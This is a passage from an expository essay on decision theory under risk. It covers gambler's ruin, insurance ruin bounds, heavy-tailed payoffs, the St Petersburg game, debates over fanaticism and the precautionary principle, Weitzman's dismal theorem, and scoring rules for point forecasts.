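Counting the whole future protects the robot's owner because the expected total on the direct route stops growing. In other gambles the prize grows fast enough to outweigh the rising chance of ruin. Suppose an agent repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that doubles its wealth with probability 51% and wipes it out otherwise. If it starts with one unit, then after $n$ rounds

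$$E[W_n] = 0.51^n \times 2^n = 1.02^n, \qquad P(\text{survival}) = 0.51^n$$

After ten rounds the mean is 1.22 units and the chance of survival is about 0.12%, or one in 840. An agent that survives has 1,024 units, and these rare cases account for the entire mean. Here, even maximising the expected total leads to near-certain ruin.

In the *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen offered a version of this gamble to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Each round has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He wanted to assume that the two Earths would not interact, since otherwise the copy might not double the value,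 and he wondered how anyone could know the offer was real. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

A risk-neutral agent can defend this answer. If two Earths are worth exactly twice as much as one, a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths is worth more than one Earth for certain, even though the gamble almost always ends in ruin. To refuse it, the agent would have to value an additional Earth less because others already exist. Diminishing value is easy to accept for money, but many utilitarians reject it for lives.

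Donors face a milder version of the same choice. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* considers a choice between $1 billion for certain and a gamble that pays $1.5 billion on average but has a 90% chance of paying nothing. Someone who would spend the money on herself should take the certain billion, because she would soon run out of useful things to buy. Money spent helping others loses its usefulness more slowly, which brings a donor closer to risk neutrality.

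Even an agent close to risk neutral can have reason to refuse Cowen's gamble, because a slight decline in the value of additional Earths is enough. An agent with power utility accepts only if $0.51 \times 2^{1-\eta}$ is greater than one, which requires a risk aversion $\eta$ below about 0.03.

Repeated play also leaves the risk-neutral agent without a best plan, even if it accepts a high chance of ruin. Each further round raises the expected value by 2%, so any plan to stop is worse than a plan to stop one round later. But never stopping leads to ruin with probability one and has an expected value of zero. An agent that always makes the best next move therefore ends up with the worst result. Bankman-Fried acknowledged in the same conversation that the mathematics of expected value works well only while the numbers are finite.

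He was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). His crime was fraud, so the sentence does not settle whether he answered Cowen correctly.

### How quickly ruin becomes likely

A gambler who stakes only part of her wealth can play the same 51% coin with far less danger. Blaise Pascal described an early form of this problem to Pierre de Fermat in 1656. Suppose she starts with $i$ pounds and bets £1 a round at even odds. She wins each bet with probability $p$, and she stops when she reaches $N$ pounds or has nothing left. With $\rho = (1-p)/p$, her probability of ruin is

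$$P(\text{ruin}) = \frac{\rho^{\,i}-\rho^{\,N}}{1-\rho^{\,N}} \quad (p \ne \tfrac12), \qquad P(\text{ruin}) = 1-\frac{i}{N} \quad (p=\tfrac12)$$

If she has no target and the odds favour her, the probability that she loses all her money is $\rho^{\,i}$. To see why, let $s$ be the chance that she ever falls £1 below her present level. Either she loses the next bet, or she wins it and must then fall by £2, so $s = (1-p) + p s^2$. The solution below one is $s = \rho$. To lose all her money she must fall by £1 a total of $i$ times, which has probability $\rho^{\,i}$.

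With the 51% coin, a gambler who starts with £10 has a 67% chance of eventual ruin, and one who starts with £100 has a 1.8% chance. If either stakes everything each round, ruin is certain in the long run. Under Kelly's rule, a gambler would stake 2% of current wealth each round.

Insurers face a similar problem, but their gains and losses can be of any size. Let $G$ be an insurer's gain in one year, with a positive mean, and let $c$ be its starting capital. If the years are independent and follow the same distribution, a bound named after the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg limits the chance that the insurer ever runs out of money:

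$$P(\text{ruin}) \le e^{-\kappa c}, \qquad \text{where } \kappa > 0 \text{ satisfies } E\big[e^{-\kappa G}\big] = 1$$

For the gambler, $\kappa$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$ and the bound is exact. If yearly gains follow a normal distribution, $\kappa$ is twice the mean divided by the variance. An insurer that holds £50 million and earns £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £5 million, has at most a 1.8% chance of ever failing. With the same average profit but a standard deviation of £10 million, the bound rises to 37%. With heavy-tailed claims, no positive $\kappa$ satisfies the equation, so the bound does not apply.

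The gambler and the insurer may survive forever because their reserves tend to grow, which makes later failure less likely. Growing reserves do not help an agent that faces the same chance $p$ of ruin in every round. Over $n$ independent rounds, its probability of ruin is

$$P(\text{ruin}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A one-in-10,000 risk of ruin per round becomes a 63% chance of ruin after 10,000 rounds and a 99.3% chance after 50,000. But if an agent starts with a 1% risk and can halve it every round, its total chance of ruin stays just under 2%, however long it continues. Small risks lead to certain ruin only if the agent keeps taking them without reducing them fast enough.

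### Going broke with a favourable coin

The biased-coin game described earlier, with its 25-dollar stake and 60% chance of heads, shows how easily people can ruin themselves even when the odds favour them. For *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) recruited mainly students of economics and finance and young professionals at finance firms, and the instructions stated the odds in bold.

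In simulations, a player who always staked between 10% and 20% of her balance on heads had a 95% chance of reaching the 250-dollar cap. Only 21% of the real players reached it, even though Haghani and Dewey counted anyone who finished with at least 200 dollars as having reached the cap. A third of the players ended with less than they started with, including the 28% who went bust, finishing with less than 2 dollars. The average payout was 91 dollars, while steady betting would have earned nearly 240 dollars.

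The average stake of 15% would have been sound if players had kept to it, but they bet too little and then too much, and some increased their bets after losing. Those who staked everything on a single toss had a 40% chance of ruin if they chose heads and a 60% chance if they chose tails. Surprisingly, 41 players bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. By the gambler's-ruin formula, someone who bet 2.50 dollars on heads every time would have had less than a 2% chance of ever running out of money.

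Because winnings were capped, staking everything was a poor choice even for a player who cared only about her expected payout. A player about to make such a bet had at most a 60% chance of collecting anything, so her expected payout was at most 150 dollars. Players knew there was a cap, but they learned its level only when a winning bet would take them to it.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how people behave when their own livelihoods are at stake. Haghani and Dewey point out that players probably did not regard 25 dollars, or even 250, as all their capital. Players who went bust lost a windfall and the chance to make it grow.

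### The argument for leaving ruin out of the average

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, believes that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool when a whole society could face ruin. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that small risks accumulate. If policy makers find a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin reasonable once, they will find the next one reasonable too, and eventually one of these risks will bring disaster. The paper therefore recommends treating any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

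Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm, because they measure harm by adding up the level of destruction over time, and ruin lasts forever. Any probability of ruin above zero therefore makes the expected harm infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. They conclude that policy makers should block an action that risks ruin unless its proposers can show with near-certainty that it is safe.

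The rule covers only irreversible harm that can spread through an entire system. Taleb and colleagues regard whether a farmer bets his farm as mostly his own business. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power, because its dangers are well studied and an accident would stay local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can cross-breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

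In their view, a person who distrusts climate models should want stronger precautions, because greater uncertainty widens the range of possible outcomes, including disastrous ones. Waiting for conclusive evidence of ruin does not help, because that evidence comes only when it is too late to act.

The chance of disaster accumulates when a society keeps taking risks of similar size, so officials should consider the total before approving each one. A single risk need not end in disaster, and a society may be able to make later risks smaller.

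The claim of infinite cost is harder to defend, and also less necessary than Taleb and colleagues suggest. The robot's owner can reject the direct route because of its expected total, without assigning an infinite cost to destruction. A commenter on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) makes a similar point about humanity. If everyone's lifetime well-being is finite and the aim is to maximise the total, extinction stops the total from growing but does not reduce it to minus infinity. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can then still apply, with extinction counted as a very large loss.

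Another commenter doubts that the benefits of genetically modified crops must be finite. The paper's definition of harm strengthens this objection, since a benefit that lasted forever would also add up to infinity if measured the same way.

Infinite losses also make it impossible to compare two dangerous options by their expected loss. Suppose growing a modified crop and banning it each carry some chance of a global famine from which humanity never recovers. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, even if one is a thousand times more likely to cause the famine. Policy makers could choose the option with the lower probability of ruin, but they would need estimates that Taleb and colleagues consider unreliable in complex systems.

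Governments have a similar difficulty when they divide limited budgets among many threats. Fabius Maximus' *Nassim Nicholas Taleb looks at the risks threatening humanity* (2016) lists pandemics, supervolcanoes and a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field among these threats. An instruction to avoid ruin "at all costs" gives a government no basis for dividing its spending between them, whereas comparing probabilities and costs gives it an imperfect one.

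Gelman is generally sympathetic to Taleb. He distrusts arguments that rest on the burden of proof, but he agrees that policy makers should treat shared risks differently from individual ones. Suppose each of a million people has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 whether the risks are independent or shared. If they are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100, and society will carry on. If everyone shares a single risk, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that everyone does. This difference matters even to somebody who rejects the idea that an outcome can be infinitely bad, because the expected number of deaths leaves out everything survivors would go on to do.

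Critics also ask who decides which dangers count as genuine. Several of Gelman's commenters want a minimum standard of plausibility, since people can imagine a catastrophe following from almost anything. The Parrott Lab, a plant-genetics group at the University of Georgia, argues that the paper's disaster scenario ignores basic biological constraints. As the lab describes the scenario, a modified crop becomes the world's main food supply and a new disease then destroys it.

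Taleb and colleagues answered a biologist's criticism by saying that the carpentry needed to build a roulette wheel has no bearing on the risks of gambling. Gelman likes the comparison, but one of his commenters objects that knowing how a wheel is made helps a gambler judge whether it is fair. *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* calls genetic modification a "subplot" in a paper about decisions made with little knowledge and a chance of extreme, system-wide harm. On that reading, errors about plants don't undermine the general principle, but a regulator applying it to a particular crop will still need a biologist to say whether the harm could spread.

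## Heavy-tailed outcomes: averages carried by rare events

In the compounding coin toss, rare paths accounted for most of the mean because wealth multiplied over many rounds. When outcomes are heavy-tailed, rare events can dominate the mean even in a single draw, so an agent that compares options by their means may be relying on events it will never observe.

### A mean that most samples miss

Suppose a machine pays at least £1 whenever somebody presses its button, and the chance that it pays more than $y$ pounds is $y^{-1.1}$. The payments follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail exponent $\alpha = 1.1$. Their mean is

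$$E[Y] = \int_1^\infty y\,\alpha y^{-\alpha-1}\,dy = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1} = 11$$

The median payment is only $2^{1/1.1}$, or about £1.88, and about 7% of payments exceed the mean. The top fraction $p$ of payments by size contributes a share $p^{\,1-1/\alpha}$ of the mean, so the top 1% contribute about 66% of it and the top one in a million contribute 28%.

A player who tried to learn the mean from experience would usually guess too low. In 1,000 presses she would probably not see any of the payments that occur once in 10,000 presses or less, although they supply 43% of the mean. The median of her average would be about £6. For large samples, the chance that the average is below £11 is close to $1/\alpha$, or 91%. Sample averages are still correct on average, because the few samples that contain a gigantic payment have averages that are far too high.

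The typical shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/11}$, where $n$ is the number of presses, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as many presses. An insurer whose claims followed this pattern would usually set its premium too low if it relied on past records. Heavy-tailed errors in a score cause a different problem, because selecting for a high score also selects for large errors.

If the exponent is 1 or lower, the integral diverges, so the mean is infinite. With an exponent of 1, the player's average would typically be about £9 after 1,000 presses and £16 after a million, and would keep rising with the logarithm of the number of presses. A second machine that always paid twice as much would also have an infinite mean, so comparing means would give her no reason to prefer it.

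### The St Petersburg game

In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a game with this property. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 if it happens on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. The expected payment is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n}\times 2^n = 1+1+1+\dots = \infty$$

The chance of winning at least $2^n$ pounds is $2/2^n$, so the prizes have roughly the same tail as a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. Half of all games pay £2, and only one in 16 pays £32 or more.

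That £31 is the expected payment if the bank can pay no more than $2^{30}$ pounds, or about £1.07 billion. Each of the first 30 prizes contributes £1. Longer runs of tails, on which the bank pays out everything it has, together contribute one more pound. The mean is infinite only if the bank can pay prizes of any size, which no bank could do, and doubling its reserves would add only £1 to the expected payment.

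Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered with the logarithmic utility described earlier. Under it, a player with £1,000 should pay at most about £11 to play, and a millionaire at most about £21.

His answer works only because the prizes grow slowly enough. If the $n$-th prize is instead $e^{2^n}$ pounds, the first four prizes are about £7, £55, £2,981 and £8.9 million. The logarithm of the $n$-th prize is then $2^n$, so the expected utility is infinite. Karl Menger pointed out that prizes with this effect can be chosen for any utility function without an upper limit. If the $n$-th prize is large enough to have a utility of at least $2^n$, every term in the expected-utility sum is at least one.

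### Fanaticism

A limit on the bank's reserves, or on how much a person can enjoy money, is easy to accept, but such limits are harder to defend when the prize is lives, as in Cowen's gamble with a second Earth.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who is choosing between two charities. One distributes bednets and is certain to prevent a death from malaria with the money. The other studies how to build computers from positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but if it succeeds it will create infinitely many happy lives. A donor who maximises expected value should fund the research, even if its chance of success is one in $10^{100}$ and the bednets would save a billion people.

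The problem arises even when every prize is finite. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero and any finite value $v$, there is some finite prize $V$ such that a chance $\varepsilon$ of $V$ is better than $v$ for certain. Anyone who maximises the expected value of something without an upper limit is a fanatic in this sense, since a chance $\varepsilon$ of any $V$ above $v/\varepsilon$ has an expected value greater than $v$.

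The question affects choices about charity. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that future civilisation might support $10^{52}$ human lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in $10^{30}$ would save $10^{20}$ lives in expectation. By this arithmetic, that reduction would outweigh almost any amount of good done today.

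Rejecting fanaticism also has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts this and every later offer, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps she holds a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years, with less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and she dies that night.

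Every swap looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory about the value of such gambles must accept one of three uncomfortable conclusions:

- it is reckless, their name for a view nearly identical to fanaticism;
- it is timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability;
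- it is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize can always compensate for the next small drop in probability. A finite number of these steps can lower the probability from one to any positive level, and by transitivity the final long shot is better than the original certain prize. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set the non-transitive option aside and examine the drawbacks of the other two.

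### Putting a ceiling on utility

Bounded utility is the most familiar way to avoid fanaticism. Suppose the woman's utility for $V$ years of life is

$$u(V) = \frac{V}{V+1{,}000}$$

which rises towards one but never reaches it. If she maximises expected utility, she stops trading at a million years with probability $0.999^6$. A million years already gives her more than 99.9% of the highest possible utility, so she would refuse any number of years, even infinitely many, at the next probability down. Her refusal is timid in exactly Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

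They find such a ceiling less believable for other goods, and least believable for bad things such as suffering. If the disvalue of suffering is bounded, then past some point a great many additional years of misery make an outcome hardly any worse.

Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to rank similar choices inconsistently. Let $V$ now be the number of good lives, in millions, with the same utility function. If no other lives count, an agent prefers a 10% chance of 20 million lives to one million for certain. If both numbers of lives are multiplied by 100, it prefers the certain option, even though the odds and the ratio between the two numbers are the same.

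The agent's choice can also depend on the distant past. If $V$ counts all the good lives ever lived, and there have already been 10 billion, the agent goes back to preferring the gamble in the larger choice. Its decision about whom to help today could depend on how many ancient Egyptians lived well, although nothing it does can affect them. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same objection against timid theories in general.

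Wilkinson's last argument, the Indology Objection, concerns agents who are unsure about the past. He argues that those who deny fanaticism will sometimes fail to rank two options the way they already know they would if they learned more. This seems irrational, because an agent who already knows what it would prefer after further research should not need to do the research.

The philosopher Jeffrey Russell objected in 2023 that fanatics cannot accept the general principles behind these arguments either. Imagine a player who maximises expected pounds and holds a ticket for the first of two independent St Petersburg games. Whatever the first game pays will be finite, and the second has an infinite mean, so once she learns the first result she would rather have a ticket for the second game, even with £1 taken off every prize. She knows this before anyone tosses a coin. If she ought to rank options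 now as she knows she will later, she should already prefer the second game minus £1. But the two games otherwise offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so the one with £1 taken off is plainly worse.

This weakens Wilkinson's case but doesn't show that fanaticism is false, since he could restrict his principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes, where this conflict does not arise. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he defends his argument about ancient Egypt against objections from Russell and from Zachary Goodsell. That argument remains a serious problem for many bounded utility functions, but fanatics also have to give up principles that look hard to deny.

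### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolas Bernoulli suspected that people neglect very unlikely events. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon turned this into a rule. He reasoned that a man of 56 does not worry about dying in the next 24 hours, which has a probability of about one in 10,000, so a reasonable person can treat anything less likely as impossible. Under this rule, only the first 13 prizes in the St Petersburg game count, so the game is worth £13.

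The rule's result depends on how the possible events are described. Suppose a flight has a one-in-5,000 chance of crashing, which is too high to ignore. If engine failure, bad weather and pilot error each account for a third of that risk, each has a probability of one in 15,000, and a passenger who considers them separately can ignore all three. Repetition is a similar problem, since small risks of ruin add up over a long series of choices.

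The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a rule of this kind on practical grounds. He argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets people ignore events with probability zero must also allow some margin of error. Wilkinson replies that a rule for ignoring probabilities below $\varepsilon$ would need its own margin, which would let people ignore probabilities below $2\varepsilon$, then $3\varepsilon$, and eventually any probability. Someone could stop this by strictly applying a fixed threshold, but would then have to justify that threshold.

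Bradley Monton, another philosopher, defends ignoring small probabilities because people live only once. The long-run case for averaging assumes many repetitions, and no donor will live long enough to repeat a one-in-a-trillion bet until it is likely to succeed. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force for choices about one's own life. But he answers that in moral choices many people are making bets, and together they may do best by maximising expected value. That is a good reason to pool ordinary risks, just as the investor in the earlier coin toss gained by dividing her money among several coins. Pooling helps little in the most extreme cases. If ten billion people each took a separate one-in-$10^{100}$ chance, the probability that any of them succeeded would be about one in $10^{90}$. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many agents making such choices,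 but that is a large assumption to base a decision about bednets on.

He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. He cites studies in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance, and in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies give good reasons not to ignore a 1% risk, but they are weaker evidence about a chance of one in $10^{100}$, because someone who fully understands that number may still prefer to save the life.

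A more systematic way to disregard unlikely extremes is to replace the mean with a statistic that they barely affect. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) applies this idea to an agent unsure which moral theory is correct. In the paper's example, a firefighting robot can reach only one of two rooms in time. The right room contains a collapsed person, and the left room has a 50% chance of containing four people and is otherwise empty. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, under which the left room scores −1 and the right −2. It has 1% credence in a theory of strict duties, under which the left room scores −10,000 and the right −1,000.

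The credence-weighted mean is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the 1% theory determines the choice and the robot goes right. The weighted median is −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so ranking by the median sends the robot left. Szabo and colleagues prove that ranking by the weighted mean is as fanatical as possible and that ranking by the median is not fanatical. They also propose a trimmed mean, which discards some extreme scores and avoids the worst form of fanaticism.

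If the robot used the median and its credences were 51% and 49%, it would ignore the second theory completely, whatever was at stake. But using the mean also has a problem, which Beckstead and Thomas describe. Anyone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and gives any credence at all to a reckless theory, must become reckless too.

### Stochastic dominance under background uncertainty

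Tarsney looks for a rule that agrees with expected value in ordinary cases but lets people decline extreme long shots. He starts from stochastic dominance, where one option dominates another if, for every level of payoff, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Hardly anyone thinks it is rational to choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposes, more unusually, that any option is permissible if no other option dominates it.

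On its own, this rule is far too lenient. For example, a gamble might have an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Neither the gamble nor doing nothing dominates, because doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death and the gamble is more likely to save somebody. The rule even allows a rescuer to choose a 51% chance of saving ten people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

This changes if the agent cares about the total value in the world and is unsure how much there already is. The gamble then moves an uncertain total up by two or down by one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the probability density of the background total, the value that does not depend on the choice. If $\beta$ has a single peak and never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives, then for every level, the gamble makes the final total more likely to exceed it. The gamble therefore dominates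 doing nothing, and the rescuer has to take it.

The result requires the tails of $\beta$ to fall no faster than exponentially, which excludes the normal distribution. Tarsney proves that, under this condition, an option with the higher expected value will dominate its rival once the background is uncertain enough. He also proves that, for any given background, some probabilities are too small for a prize of any size to produce dominance.

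To see where this threshold lies, take Tarsney's illustration of a modest background, a Laplace distribution in which 95% of the probability lies within 500 lives of the centre. Its tails are exponential, with a scale of about 166.9 lives. In the lower tail, saving one life for certain reduces the chance of ending below any given level by a fraction

$$1 - e^{-1/166.9} \approx 0.006$$

A gamble that succeeds with probability $p$ can reduce that chance by at most a fraction $p$, however large the prize. If $p$ is below about 0.6%, the gamble cannot dominate the certain rescue, so the agent may save the one life.

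Tarsney believes real uncertainty about the total value in the world is much greater than this, and the threshold falls as that uncertainty grows. With a spread a million times wider, the threshold would be about six in a billion. The rule would then permit someone to refuse a one-in-$10^{30}$ chance but could require her to accept many gambles that look reckless. Its implications also depend on uncertainty about things the choice does not affect, which will trouble anyone who found the Egyptian example decisive. Tarsney accepts this dependence and tries to make it intuitive.

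According to *Summary*, a forum post about his later paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he finds that a general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with extremely plausible principles. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt incomplete preferences, which leave some long shots unranked against certainties. This would avoid the conflict, but it would also leave them without a definite answer in the cases that made them look for a theory.

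### Giving infinite expectations a size

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) accepts unbounded utility and tries to make infinite means comparable. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which add many different infinite and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. Each hyperreal corresponds to an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … defines an infinite number called $\omega$, and 2, 4, 6, … defines $2\omega$, which is exactly twice as large.

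For the St Petersburg game, Ord adds up the contributions of all prizes no greater than $n$ and lets $n$ run through 1, 2, 3 and so on. The running total is the whole-number part of $\log_2 n$, so the expected value of the game is

$$E[Y] = \lfloor \log_2 \omega \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. This matches the earlier calculation with a limited bank, in which prizes up to $2^{30}$ contributed £30. A 50% chance of playing is now worth exactly half as much as playing, whereas under the usual treatment both are simply infinite.

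Even so, the game is worth more than any prize it can pay, a problem Ord takes from Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. A player could trade a guaranteed outcome worth $\lfloor \log_2 \omega \rfloor$ for a ticket and be certain to regret it, because any prize she wins will be finite. Ord's best guess is that decision theorists must give up the principle that a gamble cannot be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

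They would also have to give up or revise the continuity condition behind expected utility. A prize worth $\omega$ is so much larger than the St Petersburg game that any ordinary chance of winning it, however small, is better than playing, so no mixture of the prize and nothing is exactly as good as the game.

Some of the values depend on arbitrary choices. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … can be positive or negative infinity, depending on the choice of ultrafilter, which determines when two sequences count as the same number. The values also depend on the order of addition. If contributions are added by size of prize, doubling every St Petersburg prize gives two units less than double the original value. Ord suggests adding them by probability instead to avoid such results.

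Ord acknowledges that none of this removes fanaticism, because an arbitrarily small ordinary chance of an infinitely valuable outcome still beats every finite outcome. He suspects that the solution is to limit what morality can demand, so that people may sometimes choose less than the best option. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, is willing to set formal decision theory aside altogether when it leads to paradox. Both positions let the donor buy bednets, but she still needs a way to tell when the stakes are too large for the usual calculation.

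### The dismal theorem

Economists met the same problem in their estimates of the cost of climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard published what he called the dismal theorem. He asked how much people today should be willing to give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. Let $C$ be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and suppose society has power utility with risk aversion $\eta$. Leaving aside any preference for having things sooner, the answer is

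$$M = E\big[C^{-\eta}\big]$$

An extra unit is worth most when people are poorest, so the worst futures have the largest effect on $M$. With $\eta = 2$, a one-in-1,000 chance that consumption falls to 1% of today's level adds 10 to $M$. If it falls to 0.1%, the same chance adds 1,000. A future in which consumption stays the same would contribute about 1.

Weitzman argued that limited evidence makes such futures impossible to dismiss. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with unknown variance. An economist who estimates the variance from a finite number of observations has to allow for the true value being larger than the estimate. Under standard assumptions, the forecast then follows Student's t distribution, which has much heavier tails than the normal. Its lower tail shrinks more slowly than $C^{-\eta}$ grows, for any positive $\eta$, so $M$ is infinite.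 Imposing a minimum level of consumption makes $M$ finite, but its value then depends heavily on the minimum chosen, and the data provide very little guidance on that choice.

Weitzman wanted economists to be less confident in cost-benefit estimates that leave out the tail, because the omitted part might be larger than what they counted. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on cutting emissions.

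William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known climate-economy models, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case of a heavy tail combined with a utility function under which the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With risk aversion of one or more, such a function also implies that society should pay almost any amount to remove an arbitrarily small chance of total destitution. Societies do not treat asteroids or other remote threats this way, and Nordhaus saw no reason to make an exception for the climate. He also argued that a catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the evidence worsened.

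Antony Millner reviewed the dispute in 2013 and sorted the criticisms into three kinds. Some critics said the theorem was irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis, some denied that the tail was heavy, and others objected to the utility function. Millner thought the first two groups had found real gaps in Weitzman's original model, but that an extended version could close them. He found the third criticism much stronger.

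Economists who accept it must still decide how bad a catastrophe would be. Capping the harm makes the expected loss finite but leads to the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Millner showed that limiting each person's utility may not be enough, because some ways of combining individual utilities still make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society. He also pointed out that the usual welfare measures are poorly suited to disasters that change how many people ever live. His alternative, which draws on population ethics, gives catastrophes less weight, but economists who adopt it must first decide how much additional lives are worth.

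## Forecasts reduced to one number and the scores that reward them

People who plan for an uncertain quantity, such as next year's flood damage, often ask a forecaster for a single figure and later judge it against what happened, using a formula called a scoring rule. The rule determines which statistic of her probability distribution the forecaster should report to get a good score.

### Which statistic each score rewards

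Suppose a forecaster believes that flood damage $Y$, in millions of pounds, is lognormal, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for the logarithm. The mode, or most likely value, is then about 0.1 and the mean is about 3.1. Damage is below the mean in 77% of years.

Let $a$ be the figure she announces. If her employer charges her the squared error, her expected penalty is

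$$E\big[(a-Y)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-a)^2$$

which is smallest when she reports the mean. Under absolute error, $|a-Y|$, raising $a$ slightly increases the penalty in years when damage falls below it and reduces the penalty in other years. She should therefore stop where the two are equally likely, at the median. Quantile loss gives the two sides different weights:

$$\big(\mathbf{1}_{\{Y\le a\}}-\alpha\big)(a-Y)$$

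With $\alpha = 0.95$, the score penalises each pound of underestimate 19 times as heavily as a pound of overestimate, so her best report is the 95th percentile, about 11.8.

| Report (£ million) | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected quantile loss at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 0.1 | 89.4 | 2.98 | 2.83 |
| Median, 1.0 | 84.9 | **2.67** | 2.27 |
| Mean, 3.1 | **80.5** | 3.37 | 1.68 |
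| 95th percentile, 11.8 | 156.4 | 10.26 | **1.21** |

Even the mode does better than the mean on absolute error. An official who picks forecasters by that score and then budgets ten times the winning forecast for the next decade would set aside £10 million, but the expected damage is £31 million.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a less informed forecaster can get the better score when the score isn't matched to the question. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew how the price was generated and reported its true mean each day, while an "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician won on squared error. But the pessimist beat her on absolute error, by 0.96 to 0.97, and won easily on absolute percentage error, which in this case favours forecasts as close to zero as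 possible. The optimist won on relative error, which divides the absolute error by the forecast instead of the outcome.

A fourth forecaster, who knew what the statistician knew and was told in advance which score would be used, matched or beat all three on every measure. Gneiting therefore asks anyone who commissions a forecast either to disclose the score beforehand or to name the statistic they want and use a score that rewards it. In three of the four business surveys he cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error.

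### Scoring expected shortfall

For some statistics no matching score exists. One of them is expected shortfall, which banks use to measure risk.

No score can always make the correct expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, the best report. For example, one investment loses £100 for certain, and another loses £200 with probability 2.5% and nothing otherwise. Both have an expected shortfall of £100, so a score that did this would make £100 the best report for either. If a fair coin decides which investment the forecaster faces, £100 must still be the best report, because the expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores for the two investments. But the expected shortfall is now £125, because the worst 5% of cases combine a 1.25% chance of losing £200 with a 3.75% chance of losing £100.

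The difficulty disappears if the forecaster also reports value at risk. The correct pairs for the two investments are then different, since value at risk is £100 for the first and zero for the second. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that a score can reward the correct pair under mild conditions, which refuted a conjecture that such combinations were generally impossible. Let $\alpha$ now be the worst share of cases, here 0.05, so that the true value at risk is the 95th percentile of losses. For a loss $L$, a reported value at risk $v$ and a reported expected shortfall $e$ above zero, one score that works is

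$$S = \ln e + \frac{1}{e}\left(v + \frac{\max(L-v,\,0)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Lower scores are better. For any $e$, the expected value of the bracket is smallest when $v$ is the true value at risk, where it equals the expected shortfall, $\mathrm{ES}$. The expected score is then $\ln e + \mathrm{ES}/e$, which is lowest when $e = \mathrm{ES}$.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that the solution allows only joint estimates to be compared. A supervisor who receives just the expected-shortfall figures from two risk models therefore cannot use such a score to rank them.

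### Small probabilities and small penalties

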